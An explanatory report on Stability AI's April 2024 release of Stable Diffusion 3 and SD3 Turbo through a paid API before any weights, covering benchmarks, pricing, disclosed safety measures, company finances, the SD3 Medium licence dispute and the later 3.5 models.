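# Stability AI's April 2024 Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Through an API Before Its Open Weights

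## What Stability AI offered on 17 April 2024

On 17 April 2024 Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, began selling access to two new models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Turbo, through an online service for software developers. It did not publish the models for download that day and said only that it aimed to do so "soon".

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the research paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describe how this one works. In training they take an image x₀ (in practice a compressed version of one) and blend it with random noise ε:

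z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and moves against that direction in small steps, guided by the prompt at each step, until t reaches 0. Each step runs the whole network, so the time an image takes depends largely on the number of steps.

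The network's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store everything the network has learned. Someone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new images so that it can produce things it could not produce before. With an API, or application programming interface, the customer's software sends a prompt to a server and gets back a picture, but the weights stay on the server.

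Users of earlier versions were accustomed to having the weights. When Stability AI launched the first Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, it released both the code and the weights, and the model ran on most recent consumer hardware (Open Future, *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license*, 2022). The programmer Simon Willison (2022) considered this release the one crucial difference from DALL-E, OpenAI's rival system: "they released the whole thing". Stability AI also made SDXL, its large model of July 2023, available for download. For these users, a version of Stable Diffusion available only through a paid server was a product like DALL-E.

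### From waitlist to API

Stability AI's first public step was to open a waitlist for an early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 on 22 February 2024. It described a family of models with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE covered the announcement that day in *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024). Stability AI's own post, *Stable Diffusion 3*, presented the preview as a way to improve performance and safety "ahead of an open release".

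The research paper followed in March. Esser and colleagues wrote in its abstract that they would make their data, code and model weights "publicly available", and didn't mention a membership or a fee. Stability AI's second *Stable Diffusion 3* post, which summarised the paper, said the initial release would include several sizes, from 800 million to 8 billion parameters. Even the largest fitted into the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, so readers had good reason to expect that they could run it on a home computer. An early, unoptimised version took 34 seconds on that card to make an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels in 50 steps.

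Stability AI released the API on 17 April, 55 days after the preview opened. Its short announcement, *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available*, describes the two models, the partner that serves them, a chatbot in limited testing and the plan for the weights, and includes a paragraph on safety.

### The claim to match DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

Stability AI did not give the size of either model in the announcement. It based its quality claim on the research paper, whose headline results come from the eight-billion-parameter model, SD3 (8B), so customers were presumably buying that model. Stability AI claimed that Stable Diffusion 3 equals or outperforms DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6 in typography (rendering legible, correctly spelled words inside the picture) and prompt adherence (showing what the prompt asked for). It had opened its March post with the stronger claim that the model "outperforms"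 those two and a third rival, Ideogram v1, but further down it wrote "equal to or outperforms".

The evidence came from pairwise comparisons. Esser and colleagues took prompts from PartiPrompts, a public collection of test prompts, and showed human raters two images for the same prompt, each from a different model. The raters answered one of three questions: which image follows the text more faithfully, which is of higher quality and more pleasing, or which spells the requested words more accurately, ignoring everything else. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% is a tie. The opponents included five openly available models, SDXL among them, and the three closed ones.

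Rating spelling and beauty separately is a sensible way to measure preference, because a single overall vote would mix the two. But the developer ran the test on its own model, and the paper does not report the number of raters. A win rate also only compares models, so Stable Diffusion 3 could spell better than Midjourney v6 and still spell badly.

Esser and colleagues also ran GenEval, an automatic test that checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and place. Their best version of SD3 (8B) scored 0.74 overall against 0.67 for DALL-E 3. SD3 was much better at counting (0.72 against 0.47), but DALL-E 3 was better at placing objects relative to one another (0.43 against 0.33). They gave no GenEval score for Midjourney.

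An early customer's impressions fit this fairly well. In *Stable Diffusion 3 in Daz AI Studio?*, a thread on the user forum of the 3D-graphics company Daz, a user who had bought API credits in the first days found that the model handled prompts about the position and colour of several objects better than before. It still had limits with complex prompts. Short texts came out well, but longer ones took several attempts.

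### SD3 Turbo

The second model on offer is a faster version of the first. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made from SD3 (8B) by distillation, a method in which a "student" network learns to produce in a few steps what a "teacher" network produces in many. The teacher first generates training examples from prompts. The student then generates its own images, while small classifiers attached to the teacher's internal layers learn to distinguish them from the examples. The student is trained to produce images that the classifiers mistake for the examples. The process works on compressed images, which saves the memory that an earlier version of the method used to convert them back into pixels.

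Turbo needs four steps, while SD3 (8B) takes 50. Sauer and colleagues ran their own human study to see how using fewer steps affected the images, with 128 of the harder PartiPrompts. Each model made four images per prompt, and evaluators had to pick one of two images, with no option to call a draw. Turbo matched its teacher in image quality but followed the prompt slightly less well. Its typical failures were merging separate objects, muddling spatial detail and ignoring negations, for example in a prompt such as "a bench without any cats on it".

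Christian Laforte, then Stability AI's chief technology officer and interim co-chief executive, told the technology news site VentureBeat that Turbo was "up to 10X faster" than Stable Diffusion 3 and that its images were on average "almost as good". Timings from Fireworks AI, the company that served the models, are consistent with the speed figure. Its launch post reported 3.8 seconds for a 1024 by 1024 image from Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.37 seconds for one from Turbo, a ratio of slightly more than ten.

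### Who ran the service, and what it cost

Customers reached both models through Stability AI's Developer Platform. Stability AI issued the access keys and billed customers, while Fireworks AI, a firm that runs other companies' models on its own optimised servers, ran the models. A developer's request contained a prompt and optional settings such as the shape of the picture, a list of things to avoid and a seed (a number that makes a result repeatable). Laforte told VentureBeat that Stability AI had chosen Fireworks AI for its skill with machine-learning compilers, the software that translates a model into efficient instructions for a chip.

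With this partner, Stability AI promised business customers 99.9% availability, an ordinary commercial figure that allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The announcement does not include terms for compensating customers if the service fell short.

Stability AI also offered Stable Assistant Beta, a chatbot for people who do not write software, to a limited number of invited users. It combined Stable Diffusion 3 with Stable LM 2 12B, a language model the company had released earlier that month, so users could ask for a picture in conversation and then ask for changes. SiliconANGLE's *Stable Diffusion 3 now available via API providing access to developers* (2024) compared the chatbot to ChatGPT Plus, which by then had DALL-E 3 built in.

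Stability AI charged in credits. The Daz user paid $10 for 1,000 of them, or one cent each, and copied the prices from the Developer Platform three days after the launch. Each successful one-megapixel image cost 6.5 credits with Stable Diffusion 3 and between 0.2 and 0.6 credits with SDXL, depending on the number of steps. MIT Docubase's *Stable Diffusion*, an entry in a university database of media tools, gives the same three figures and adds that new users got 25 free credits, enough for three Stable Diffusion 3 images. Fireworks AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Turbo*, an undated model page, lists Turbo at $0.04 per image, or four credits.

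A thousand images from Stable Diffusion 3 therefore cost 1,000 × 6.5 × $0.01 = $65. The same number cost $40 from Turbo and between $2 and $6 from SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 was thus between 11 and 33 times as expensive as SDXL, while Turbo was less than 40% cheaper than Stable Diffusion 3 even though it ran in a tenth of the time. Computing time alone can't explain these prices; customers were also paying for the newest model. Puter's *Stability AI (Stable Diffusion) API Pricing* (2026) still lists 6.5 and 4 credits for the successors, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Large Turbo, with a credit still at one cent.

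### What the company promised about the weights

Stability AI wrote that it would "aim to make the model weights available for self-hosting", which means running the model on machines that the user owns or rents. Users would need "a Stability AI Membership". The company gave no date, writing "soon" in one place and "in the near future" in another. Laforte used nearly the same words to VentureBeat.

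The membership was a licensing scheme that Stability AI had introduced in December 2023. Under the terms announced then, a free tier covered personal use and research, a professional tier at $20 a month covered commercial use on the member's own machines, and large companies negotiated the terms of a third tier. For a small business, the professional tier's monthly fee would have bought about 307 Stable Diffusion 3 images through the API, whereas a business running the model on its own graphics card could make as many as the card could produce. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, said in VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money?* that new users would need a membership for non-commercial use as well.

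Four kinds of access are easy to run together here:

- **Hosted access** is what went on sale in April. The provider keeps the weights, charges by the image, and can change the model, filter requests or withdraw the service.
- **Licensed self-hosting** puts the weights in the user's hands, under terms that say what the user may do with them.
- **Open weights** are weights that anyone can download. The licence may still restrict their use.
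- **Open source**, in the sense of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition, requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose.

Even the 2022 release fell short of that last standard, because its licence prohibited certain uses. Mostaque seems to have accepted this. According to *Stability AI Introduces Paid Membership for Commercial Utilization of its AI Models*, he promised "open models" with accessible code and weights and likened them to Llama 2, Meta's language model, which could be downloaded but was not strictly open source.

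By these definitions, Stability AI promised licensed self-hosting in April. In the same paragraph, however, it called the coming event an "open release", and readers interpreted the promise differently. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 available via API, open-weights release coming soon* referred to open weights in its headline and to "Stability AI members" in its text. In the Daz thread, the first poster considered the licence for the coming weights unclear, and a commenter replied with a second-hand report that the interim chief executive had promised open source. The Decoder's headline was not exactly wrong, because a membership with a free tier could in practice come close to open weights for hobbyists and researchers while remaining a paid licence for businesses.

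Stability AI invited companies to get in touch about "enterprise deployment options, including self-hosting", which suggests that large customers could negotiate for the weights before the public saw them. It also did not specify which weights it would release to the public. It referred only to "the model", which it was still working to improve, and did not mention the range of sizes described in its February and March posts. Stability AI could therefore publish a model of another size, or a later version, and still say that it had kept its word. The first weights, released in June, were for a model with two billion parameters.

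## What Stability AI said about safety and which safeguards it disclosed

The April announcement has a four-sentence paragraph on safety. Stability AI had used most of the wording in its February post on the early preview, and it used it again in June in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, its post about the two-billion-parameter model whose weights came out first. Although the surrounding text changed, each time the company said it believed in "safe, responsible AI practices" and had taken "reasonable steps" to keep bad actors from misusing the model, from training through to deployment.

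| | February: early preview | April: API | June: SD3 Medium weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps against misuse | "reasonable steps" | "reasonable steps" | "reasonable steps" |
| Safeguards | "numerous safeguards", introduced for the preview | no mention | "numerous safeguards to prevent harms" |
| Testing | one stage in a list | one stage in a list | the list, plus "extensive internal and external testing" |
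| Outlook | "innovate further with integrity" as the public release approaches | "innovate further with integrity" while improving the model | as in April |
| Where to read more | nothing | nothing | the company's Stable Safety page |

In the April paragraph, Stability AI named no measures, tests or results, so outsiders could not check whether it had taken "reasonable steps."

The February version is hardly better, since it gives no example of its "numerous safeguards". The Digital Insider's news story *Stability AI previews Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* described the company as working with experts to test the model, but the post mentioned only collaborating with "researchers, experts, and our community". In June the company claimed outside testing but did not name the testers or report what they found. The June post is marked as edited on 5 July, but the sentence about testing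 predates that edit, because 404 Media quoted it in a story on the launch.

In its February post, Stability AI gave safety as one purpose of the preview. In its April announcement, it said only that it was working "to improve the model in advance of its open release", and gave no safety reason for selling API access before releasing the weights.

On launch day, Laforte told VentureBeat that the company had "a number of safeguards that help prevent misuse of SD3" and was refining them "based on user feedback", so the April wording doesn't mean that the safeguards had been removed. The February sentence was most likely cut because it was about preparing the preview, which was over. Laforte's remark also suggests a use for a period of hosted access, because a provider that learns of a weak filter can change it on its own server. But he didn't say which safeguards he meant or give an example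 of one that feedback had changed.

### Filters on the training data

A company can apply safeguards to the training data, to the weights, to the hosted service, or through the licence and rules that users accept. For Stable Diffusion 3, the most concrete disclosure at the time was about the training data and appeared in the March research paper. The February post had lacked this detail. PetaPixel's *Stability AI Preview Next-Gen AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) remarked that the company was discussing safety but saying almost nothing about training data, while the photo agency Getty Images was suing it over the alleged use of 12 million photographs.

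Before the large training runs, Esser and colleagues used automatic detectors to remove explicit sexual content from their images. They also removed duplicates and images that their rating systems scored low for aesthetics. They list all three steps under "mitigations", though the aesthetic filter is meant to improve picture quality and does little against misuse. The sexual-content filter is based on the idea that a model has difficulty generating what rarely appears in its training data. The researchers did not report how strict the detectors were or how many images they removed, and they listed no separate check for images of child sexual abuse.

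The researchers explained the removal of duplicates in much more detail. A network trained many times on the same picture may learn to reproduce it almost exactly, which is called memorisation. To find duplicates, the researchers used SSCD, a tool for detecting copied images, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They grouped these lists into 16,000 clusters, searched each one for close matches and discarded the extra copies.

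To test whether this reduced memorisation, Esser and colleagues then trained two small models using the architecture of the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. For one model they removed only exact copies from the training data, and for the other they removed near-copies as well. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated training examples and generated 500 images from each example's text prompt, or 175 million images per model.

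Every one of the 500 images starts from different random noise, so they ought to differ from one another. If many come out nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing a training picture. To measure how far apart two images x and y are, the researchers cut each into 16 tiles and took the largest difference between tiles:

d(x, y) = max_k ‖x_k − y_k‖

Here x_k and y_k are the k-th tiles of the two images. The maximum is used because two unrelated pictures with the same grey background would look alike on average, but at least one pair of tiles will usually differ clearly. The researchers counted images as memorised if they belonged to a group of at least ten in which every pair was closer than 0.15. By that count, removing near-copies cut the number of potentially memorised images to a fifth.

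A fivefold fall is a good result, but it was measured only on the small test models. Esser and colleagues did not run this test on Stable Diffusion 3, and the ratio may not hold for a different architecture with eight billion parameters. The test also covers only copying, so it does not measure how easily someone could use the model to make, for example, a fake nude of a classmate or a forged news photograph.

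The paper does not discuss such harms. In their impact statement, the researchers wrote that their work had many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here", and they referred readers to a survey of the field. Statements like this are often boilerplate, so I would not take this one as a sign of indifference, but the paper is no substitute for a risk assessment.

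### Filters and rules around the API

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, gives the fullest account of how the company polices its hosted service.

Customers must first agree to an acceptable use policy. They must be at least 18, and they may not use the models to break the law, exploit children or deceive people. A text filter screens each prompt. If a customer uploads a picture, a classifier checks it for sexual content. Another system compares its digital fingerprint, or hash, with a database of known child abuse images and rejects any match. Stability AI also screens what the models produce.

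Moderators review flagged prompts and images, along with some that the software did not flag, and can warn users or close their accounts. A business that builds a product on the API can attach an identifier to each request, which helps it find which of its users caused a problem.

Pictures made through the API carry a record of their origin under C2PA, an industry standard for labelling media. The record gives the model's name and version, and Stability AI seals it with a cryptographic certificate. The company also described building safeguards into the weights through further training and "safety LoRAs", which are small sets of additional weights. It chooses these based on red teaming, in which testers try to get forbidden output from a model.

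Stability AI did not give a starting date for any of the filters, so we can't tell which ones applied to Stable Diffusion 3 customers on launch day, 17 April 2024. The report does cover that month, and Laforte's remark implies that some safeguards were in place. Stability AI also did not explain how it divided the filtering work with Fireworks AI, which ran the models.

*Stable Safety*, the page that sets out Stability AI's general policy, has the same limitation. The November 2026 version lists filters on prompts and outputs in the company's hosted services, filters on training data, and a licence that forbids unlawful or exploitative use. A page of that name existed in April 2024, but it now refers to the transparency report, so the company has rewritten at least part of it since.

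The only enforcement figure in the report is that Stability AI sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that passes such cases to the police. Several of the 13 may concern the same user. Without the number of requests or uploads, it is impossible to tell whether the figure reflects little abuse or little detection.

### The child-safety commitments

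On 23 April 2024, six days after the API launch, the nonprofit Thorn (2024) announced commitments by AI companies. Thorn builds technology against child sexual abuse, and it had drawn up the commitments with All Tech Is Human, a group that works on responsible technology. Stability AI signed them alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, and agreed to publish progress updates every year from 2025.

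Stability AI made specific commitments in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. It promised to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data, stress-test its models, check inputs and outputs for abusive material, and include a child-safety section in its model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. It also promised "phased deployment when risks are unknown", with monitoring for abuse before a broad launch.

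That last promise is the closest Stability AI came that spring to a safety argument for opening an API before publishing weights. But it concerns only the sexual abuse of children, and the company did not apply it to Stable Diffusion 3 or explain when risks count as unknown.

In September 2023, Stability AI joined the second group of companies to accept the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which include internal and external security testing before release and public reporting of what a system can and cannot do. In its April announcement, the company did not say whether it had done that testing for Stable Diffusion 3.

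The later transparency report includes some details missing from the April paragraph. Stability AI reported that it had stress-tested all its generative models for the ability to produce child abuse material and found no problem in any of them. The testers used prompts for adult nudity and sex as a stand-in, reasoning that a model that can't produce those is unlikely to produce the illegal material.

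A British police unit that specialises in online child abuse also tested Stable Diffusion 3 "prior to release" and could not get it to generate child abuse material. This is the most specific safety result the company has given for the model. However, "release" could mean the April API or the June weights, and the company did not disclose the model's size or the number of attempts. If the police tested the API model before 17 April, Stability AI left its best safety evidence out of the announcement.

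Stability AI compared "a subset" of its current training data with hash lists of known abuse images and found no matches. It did not give the size of the subset, and a hash list can only detect images that someone has already identified.

In April 2024, Stability AI promised to include provenance information by default in any image or video its models output. A year later, it had kept this promise for its API but not for its openly released models, where it said further work was needed.

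Everything in Stability AI's transparency report is the company's own account. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's progress report on the signatories, links to it and states that Thorn has not audited or confirmed what the companies reported. Stability AI has given two dates for joining a training programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse. The transparency report gives July 2024, while a February 2026 post announcing that the company had become a full member gives 2025. Stability AI does not seem to have published a second transparency report, for the year to April 2026.

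### Too much safety, or too little

Some users had thought Stability AI cared too much about safety since at least November 2022, when the company released Stable Diffusion 2 and made it harder to generate sexual images, pictures of celebrities and imitations of particular artists. According to Fortune (2022), the company restricted sexual images by cleaning the training data. Mostaque told users that the company had to block either images of children or pornography.

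The argument for this is that image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model that can draw both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no such picture. Stability AI gave the same reason in the 2024 principles for keeping the two kinds of image apart. I find the argument convincing, though following it has a real drawback for people who want to draw nude adults for legitimate purposes.

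In December 2023, two months before the preview, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge public collection of links to captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse images, more than a thousand of them confirmed. Developers had trained earlier versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of that collection. The finding raised a more basic worry than the one about combining concepts, which was that a model might have learned from actual abuse images. Stability AI wrote in the transparency report that it draws on open datasets and "responsibly sourced" public websites, but it did not name the datasets.

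There was also evidence of harm from models already in circulation. In August 2024 Common Sense Media (2024), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, reported that people had used Stable Diffusion to make lifelike images of child sexual abuse and had sold them online. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported that new plaintiffs had joined a lawsuit against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The new plaintiffs allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

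When SD3 Medium came out in June 2024 and drew human bodies badly, users on Reddit cited the company's statements about safety and argued that it had left adult images out of the training data, 404 Media reported. They were probably right about the filtering, which Esser and colleagues had described in March, but that does not establish whether it caused the bad anatomy.

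## The wait for the weights, the reaction, and what was published

Stability AI published the first Stable Diffusion 3 weights on 12 June 2024, 56 days after it opened the API. Many users were soon angry, but almost all of the recorded anger was about the model and licence they received in June. Few published sources describe how users reacted to the wait itself, and those show more uncertainty than outrage.

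Mostaque's departure in March, before the API existed, had left users uneasy about whether the company would keep publishing its models. On 25 March Laforte replied to one of them on X that "the plan hasn't changed" and that the open release would include "source code and weights". INCPAK, a Pakistani news site, took this as confirmation that the model would be open source and reported that the reply had eased tensions. But Laforte had not mentioned the licence, so he had promised less than the news story suggested.

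The first poster in the Daz forum thread, who had paid for API credits, wrote around 20 April that a public release was "rumored to arrive at some point", although Stability AI had announced its plan for that release three days earlier. Another commenter replied that the release would be open source and linked to a post from March, apparently part of the exchange with Laforte.

As far as this customer knew, Daz AI Studio, the 3D company's own image generator, ran on SDXL. Anyone building on SDXL had to decide whether to keep training add-ons for it or wait for Stable Diffusion 3, because add-ons made for one model would have to be retrained for the other. The API didn't help with that decision. The tone of the thread is curious and a little impatient. In one test, the customer asked the model for a picture of a security monitor showing the words "release date" and "soon?".

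The clearest statement that some people resented the API is in *Stable Diffusion 3 is Free for Everyone*, an issue of the newsletter Creators' AI. Ekaterina (2024) wrote that paid access "caused a mixed reaction from the community expecting an open release" and considered charging for access contrary to the principles that Stability AI had promoted. But the issue appeared on 11 July, after a month of quarrels over the June release, and the passage quotes no users.

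### Why the weights did not come out in April

Stability AI said the model needed more work, through Laforte in March and again in April. There is no reason to doubt that work was going on, but the weights published in June belonged to a different, smaller model. If the company had only been finishing the model it was selling, it should have released that model's weights.

The state of SD3 Medium in June doesn't support this explanation much either. In its July post *License Update*, Stability AI said that SD3 Medium had outperformed SDXL in most cases in initial testing, but that users then "quickly identified" serious problems with body poses and certain words. The company called the model "still a work in progress". Either much of the spring's work had gone into other models, or eight weeks had not been enough.

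Safety is a possible reason for the delay, but the evidence for it is weak. Stability AI had tied its February preview to safety, but in April it gave no safety reason for releasing the API before the weights. The Decoder noted in April that people could modify earlier versions of Stable Diffusion to make exploitative pornography, while Midjourney and other leading models had strong safeguards. That is a good reason to test a model before publishing its weights, but it doesn't establish that testing took up the eight weeks, and Stability AI has given no dates for the testing it claimed in June.

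There is far more evidence about money. In an October 2023 forecast, which Forbes obtained and The Decoder summarised, Stability AI's management expected expenses of $153 million ($99 million for computing and $54 million for staff) and income of $11 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash. Fortune (2024) reported when Mostaque resigned that the company had explored a sale that autumn while investors pressed management over its finances. The company introduced its paid membership in December, so it was already trying to earn money from its downloadable models before it announced Stable Diffusion 3.

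Mostaque left in March. He said in Stability AI's statement on his departure that it was time "to ensure AI remains open and decentralised", while Forbes later reported that he had been forced out for mismanaging the company. Laforte and Shan Shan Wong became interim co-chief executives. On the evening of 17 April, the day the API opened, the company told staff in a memo that it was laying off about 20 people, a tenth of the workforce. UKTN's *AI startup Stability lays off 10% of staff* (2024) quotes the memo's aim of putting the business on "a more sustainable path".

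Four weeks into the wait, the technology publication The Information reported that Stability AI had been talking to at least one possible buyer. Palazzolo's *Stability AI, Facing Cash Crunch, Discusses Sale* cited a person involved in the conversations. Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* repeated the publication's figures: revenue of less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, a loss of more than $30 million, and close to $100 million in unpaid bills to cloud providers and others.

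Sales of Stable Diffusion 3 images could not have closed a gap of that size. At 6.5 cents an image, Stability AI would have had to sell about 460 million images to cover one quarter's loss, even if computing had been free. An exclusive model could still have mattered to a buyer or investor, because customers who wanted it had to pay the company.

When Stability AI announced the release date for SD3 Medium, The Decoder inferred in *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) that the company was "probably holding back the most powerful model because it needs to make money". Stability AI did not give revenue as its reason.

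On 25 June, thirteen days after the release, Stability AI (2024) announced a group of new investors, with Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, as executive chairman and Prem Akkaraju, formerly of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. A person familiar with the deal put their investment at about $80 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) cited reports that suppliers had also forgiven over $100 million in debt and $300 million in future spending commitments.

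In the same announcement, Stability AI said Stable Diffusion 3 had been downloaded more than two million times since its launch that month. So the company could gain from releasing weights as well as from withholding them, since free weights were useful in courting investors. Offering a smaller model for free and a larger one for a fee would have let it do both. Akkaraju's description of the business that December fits this arrangement. At a conference held by Fortune (2024), he said the company had no debt and "triple digit growth", but he would not disclose its revenue. By then its business centred on the API and licensing.

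Unfinished work may well account for much of the eight-week delay, but it does not explain why Stability AI, once it was ready to publish a model, withheld the weights of the one it had been selling since April. The need for money therefore explains the choice of model better than it explains the delay.

### SD3 Medium against the April promise

Laforte announced the date on 3 June at Computex, a computer trade fair in Taipei, on stage with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD. SD3 Medium has two billion parameters, a quarter as many as SD3 (8B). In the common format of two bytes per parameter, its main network needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for the larger model's. The parts that process the prompt need additional memory.

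Stability AI presented SD3 Medium's small size as an advantage because the model could run on ordinary PCs and laptops. Many more people could use it than could have used the larger model. But the company had reported in March that SD3 (8B) fitted on a high-end gaming card, so hardware was no reason to withhold its weights from everyone. SD3 Large, evidently the eight-billion-parameter model under a new name, and SD3 Ultra stayed on paid services, including Stable Assistant and Stable Artisan, a bot for the chat platform Discord.

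The March research paper gives a rough idea of what users lost with the smaller model. In its GenEval test, object-detection software marks each picture right or wrong. The prompts fall into six groups: single objects, pairs, counting, colours, relative position, and matching each colour to the right object. The overall score is the average pass rate across the groups.

At the same resolution, Esser and colleagues scored the eight-billion-parameter model at 0.68 and the two-billion-parameter model at 0.62. The smaller model got about 38 pictures in 100 wrong and the larger one 32, so the smaller made nearly a fifth more mistakes. Both scores come from before preference tuning, which is further training on pairs of images in which people have marked the better one. The paper's best score, 0.74, came after that tuning and at a higher resolution, so comparing it with 0.62 would double the apparent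 gap.

DALL-E 3's score of 0.67 lies between the two. The company's April claim to equal or beat DALL-E 3 therefore did not hold for the model people could download. However, the researchers tested a version from March, which may have differed from the one published in June. GenEval also does not measure beauty, spelling or anatomy, so its scores could not reflect the badly drawn human bodies that users complained about most.

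Stability AI had promised to release the weights "soon", and eight weeks is a fair reading of that word. But a customer who had tested Stable Diffusion 3 through the API in April, liked it and waited to run it at home received a different model in June.

### The licence and Civitai's ban

Stability AI edited its June announcement on 5 July, and the page now describes the terms introduced that month, apart from one leftover reference to a "Non-Commercial Research" licence. The Decoder recorded the original terms on launch day. Researchers and hobbyists could use the weights for non-commercial purposes under a research licence. Commercial use required a Creator licence, starting at $20 a month, for firms with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in investment raised, and fewer than a million monthly users. Larger businesses needed an Enterprise licence. Mostaque had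 once said that new users would need a membership even for non-commercial use, but the launch terms did not require one.

The serious objections to the licence concerned fine-tuned models. Much of Stable Diffusion's popularity depended on Civitai, a website where people share models they have made from Stable Diffusion. On 17 June Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, announced a temporary ban on all SD3 models, as 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reported. The ban also covered any model trained on pictures SD3 had generated.

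Maier thought the licence gave Stability AI "too much power" over models fine-tuned from SD3 Medium and over models with a different origin trained on a few thousand SD3 pictures. If the licence covered both, its owner could later demand payment or make people take their models down. Maier feared that this owner might not be Stability AI, given Stability AI's "current status". The company's financial trouble made the licence more alarming, because a buyer might enforce terms that Stability AI had no wish to enforce.

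Kent Keirsey, who founded the image-generation company Invoke, read the licence similarly. He thought Stability AI would count fine-tuned versions as derivative works, which their makers would not own. He accepted that the company needed revenue but considered this the wrong way to get it. Later in June, Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, launched the Open Model Initiative to develop models under more permissive licences. 404 Media noted that the initiative was mostly a chat server at that point.

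They complained about the restrictive terms on weights they already had. Nobody in this dispute argued that Stability AI should have published the weights two months earlier.

Stability AI replaced the licence on 5 July. Under the new Community License, a business could use the models commercially for free if its annual revenue was $1 million or less. That saved a small studio $240 a year. It mattered more to a start-up with several million dollars of investment and no sales, which the Creator licence had excluded. Commercial users had to fill in a short form, and the company did not limit how many images anyone could make.

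In the *License Update*, the company also addressed Maier's main fear by promising never to ask people to delete their images or fine-tuned models, provided they complied with the law, the licence and the company's usage policy. Civitai had said its ban would last until the terms were clarified, and it lifted the ban after the change.

The company admitted in the same post that SD3 Medium "didn't meet our community's high expectations". The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* called this an apology, although Stability AI did not use the word. The company also promised a "much improved version in the coming weeks", but the replacement took 109 days.

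### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the end of the April models

Almost five months after the API launch, Stability AI's larger model, SD3 Large, was still a hosted product. On 4 September it also went on sale through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which businesses rent AI models, as AWS's *Stability AI's Top 3 Text-to-Image Models Now Available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced. Stability AI recommended it for high-volume work such as marketing campaigns.

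On 22 October the company finally released the weights of a model of about the same size. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters, and a four-step Turbo version distilled from it. A Medium version with 2.5 billion parameters followed a week later. All three came under the Community License, so hobbyists and small businesses could run a large model without paying for a license.

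| Model | Parameters | First available through the API or another paid service | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 (8B), later SD3 Large | 8 billion | 17 April 2024 | Apparently never |
| SD3 Turbo | not stated at launch | 17 April 2024 | Apparently never |
| SD3 Medium | 2 billion | 12 June 2024 | 12 June 2024 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | October 2024 | 22 October 2024 |
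| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | not stated | October 2024 | 22 October 2024 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.5 billion | October 2024 | 29 October 2024 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, published 188 days after the April model's API release, is probably a close relative of that model. But Stability AI said that it had "further" developed the model instead of making a quick fix, and it described changes meant to make fine-tuning easier. One of these was query-key normalisation. The network compares each part of the image or prompt with the others by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key. If those numbers grow too large during training, the comparison becomes erratic and the training can fail, so normalisation rescales both lists before they are multiplied.

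This technique alone does not distinguish the two models, since the March paper had already used it for high-resolution training. The behaviour the company described is better evidence of a change. Stability AI warned that Stable Diffusion 3.5 might produce more varied pictures from the same prompt with different seeds, and that vague prompts might give less predictable results. It said the variation was intentional, to keep a wide range of styles in a model that others would adapt.

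In October, the company called SD3 Medium the first open release in the series and listed only 3.5 models as new ones. It does not appear ever to have published the weights of the model it offered through the API in April, though some large customers may have obtained them privately.

Stability AI appears to have retired the Stable Diffusion 3 API models in April 2025, a year after their launch, and redirected requests for them to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The exact date is not firmly established, but later notices are consistent with it. Stability AI's *API Price Update* (2025), dated 9 July, gave two weeks' notice that two other services would close, one of them for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.6. It named the 3.5 family as the company's latest base models and did not mention Stable Diffusion 3, as expected if that service had already closed. 3.5 Large also replaced SD3 Large on Amazon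 Bedrock, and AWS's *Stability AI models* states that Amazon is phasing out the Stability models it no longer lists.

Anyone who downloaded SD3 Medium in June 2024 can still run it, though it draws anatomy badly. The better model that customers paid to use in April is no longer publicly available. Customers who saved a prompt and seed from that spring can use them with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they have no reason to expect the same image.

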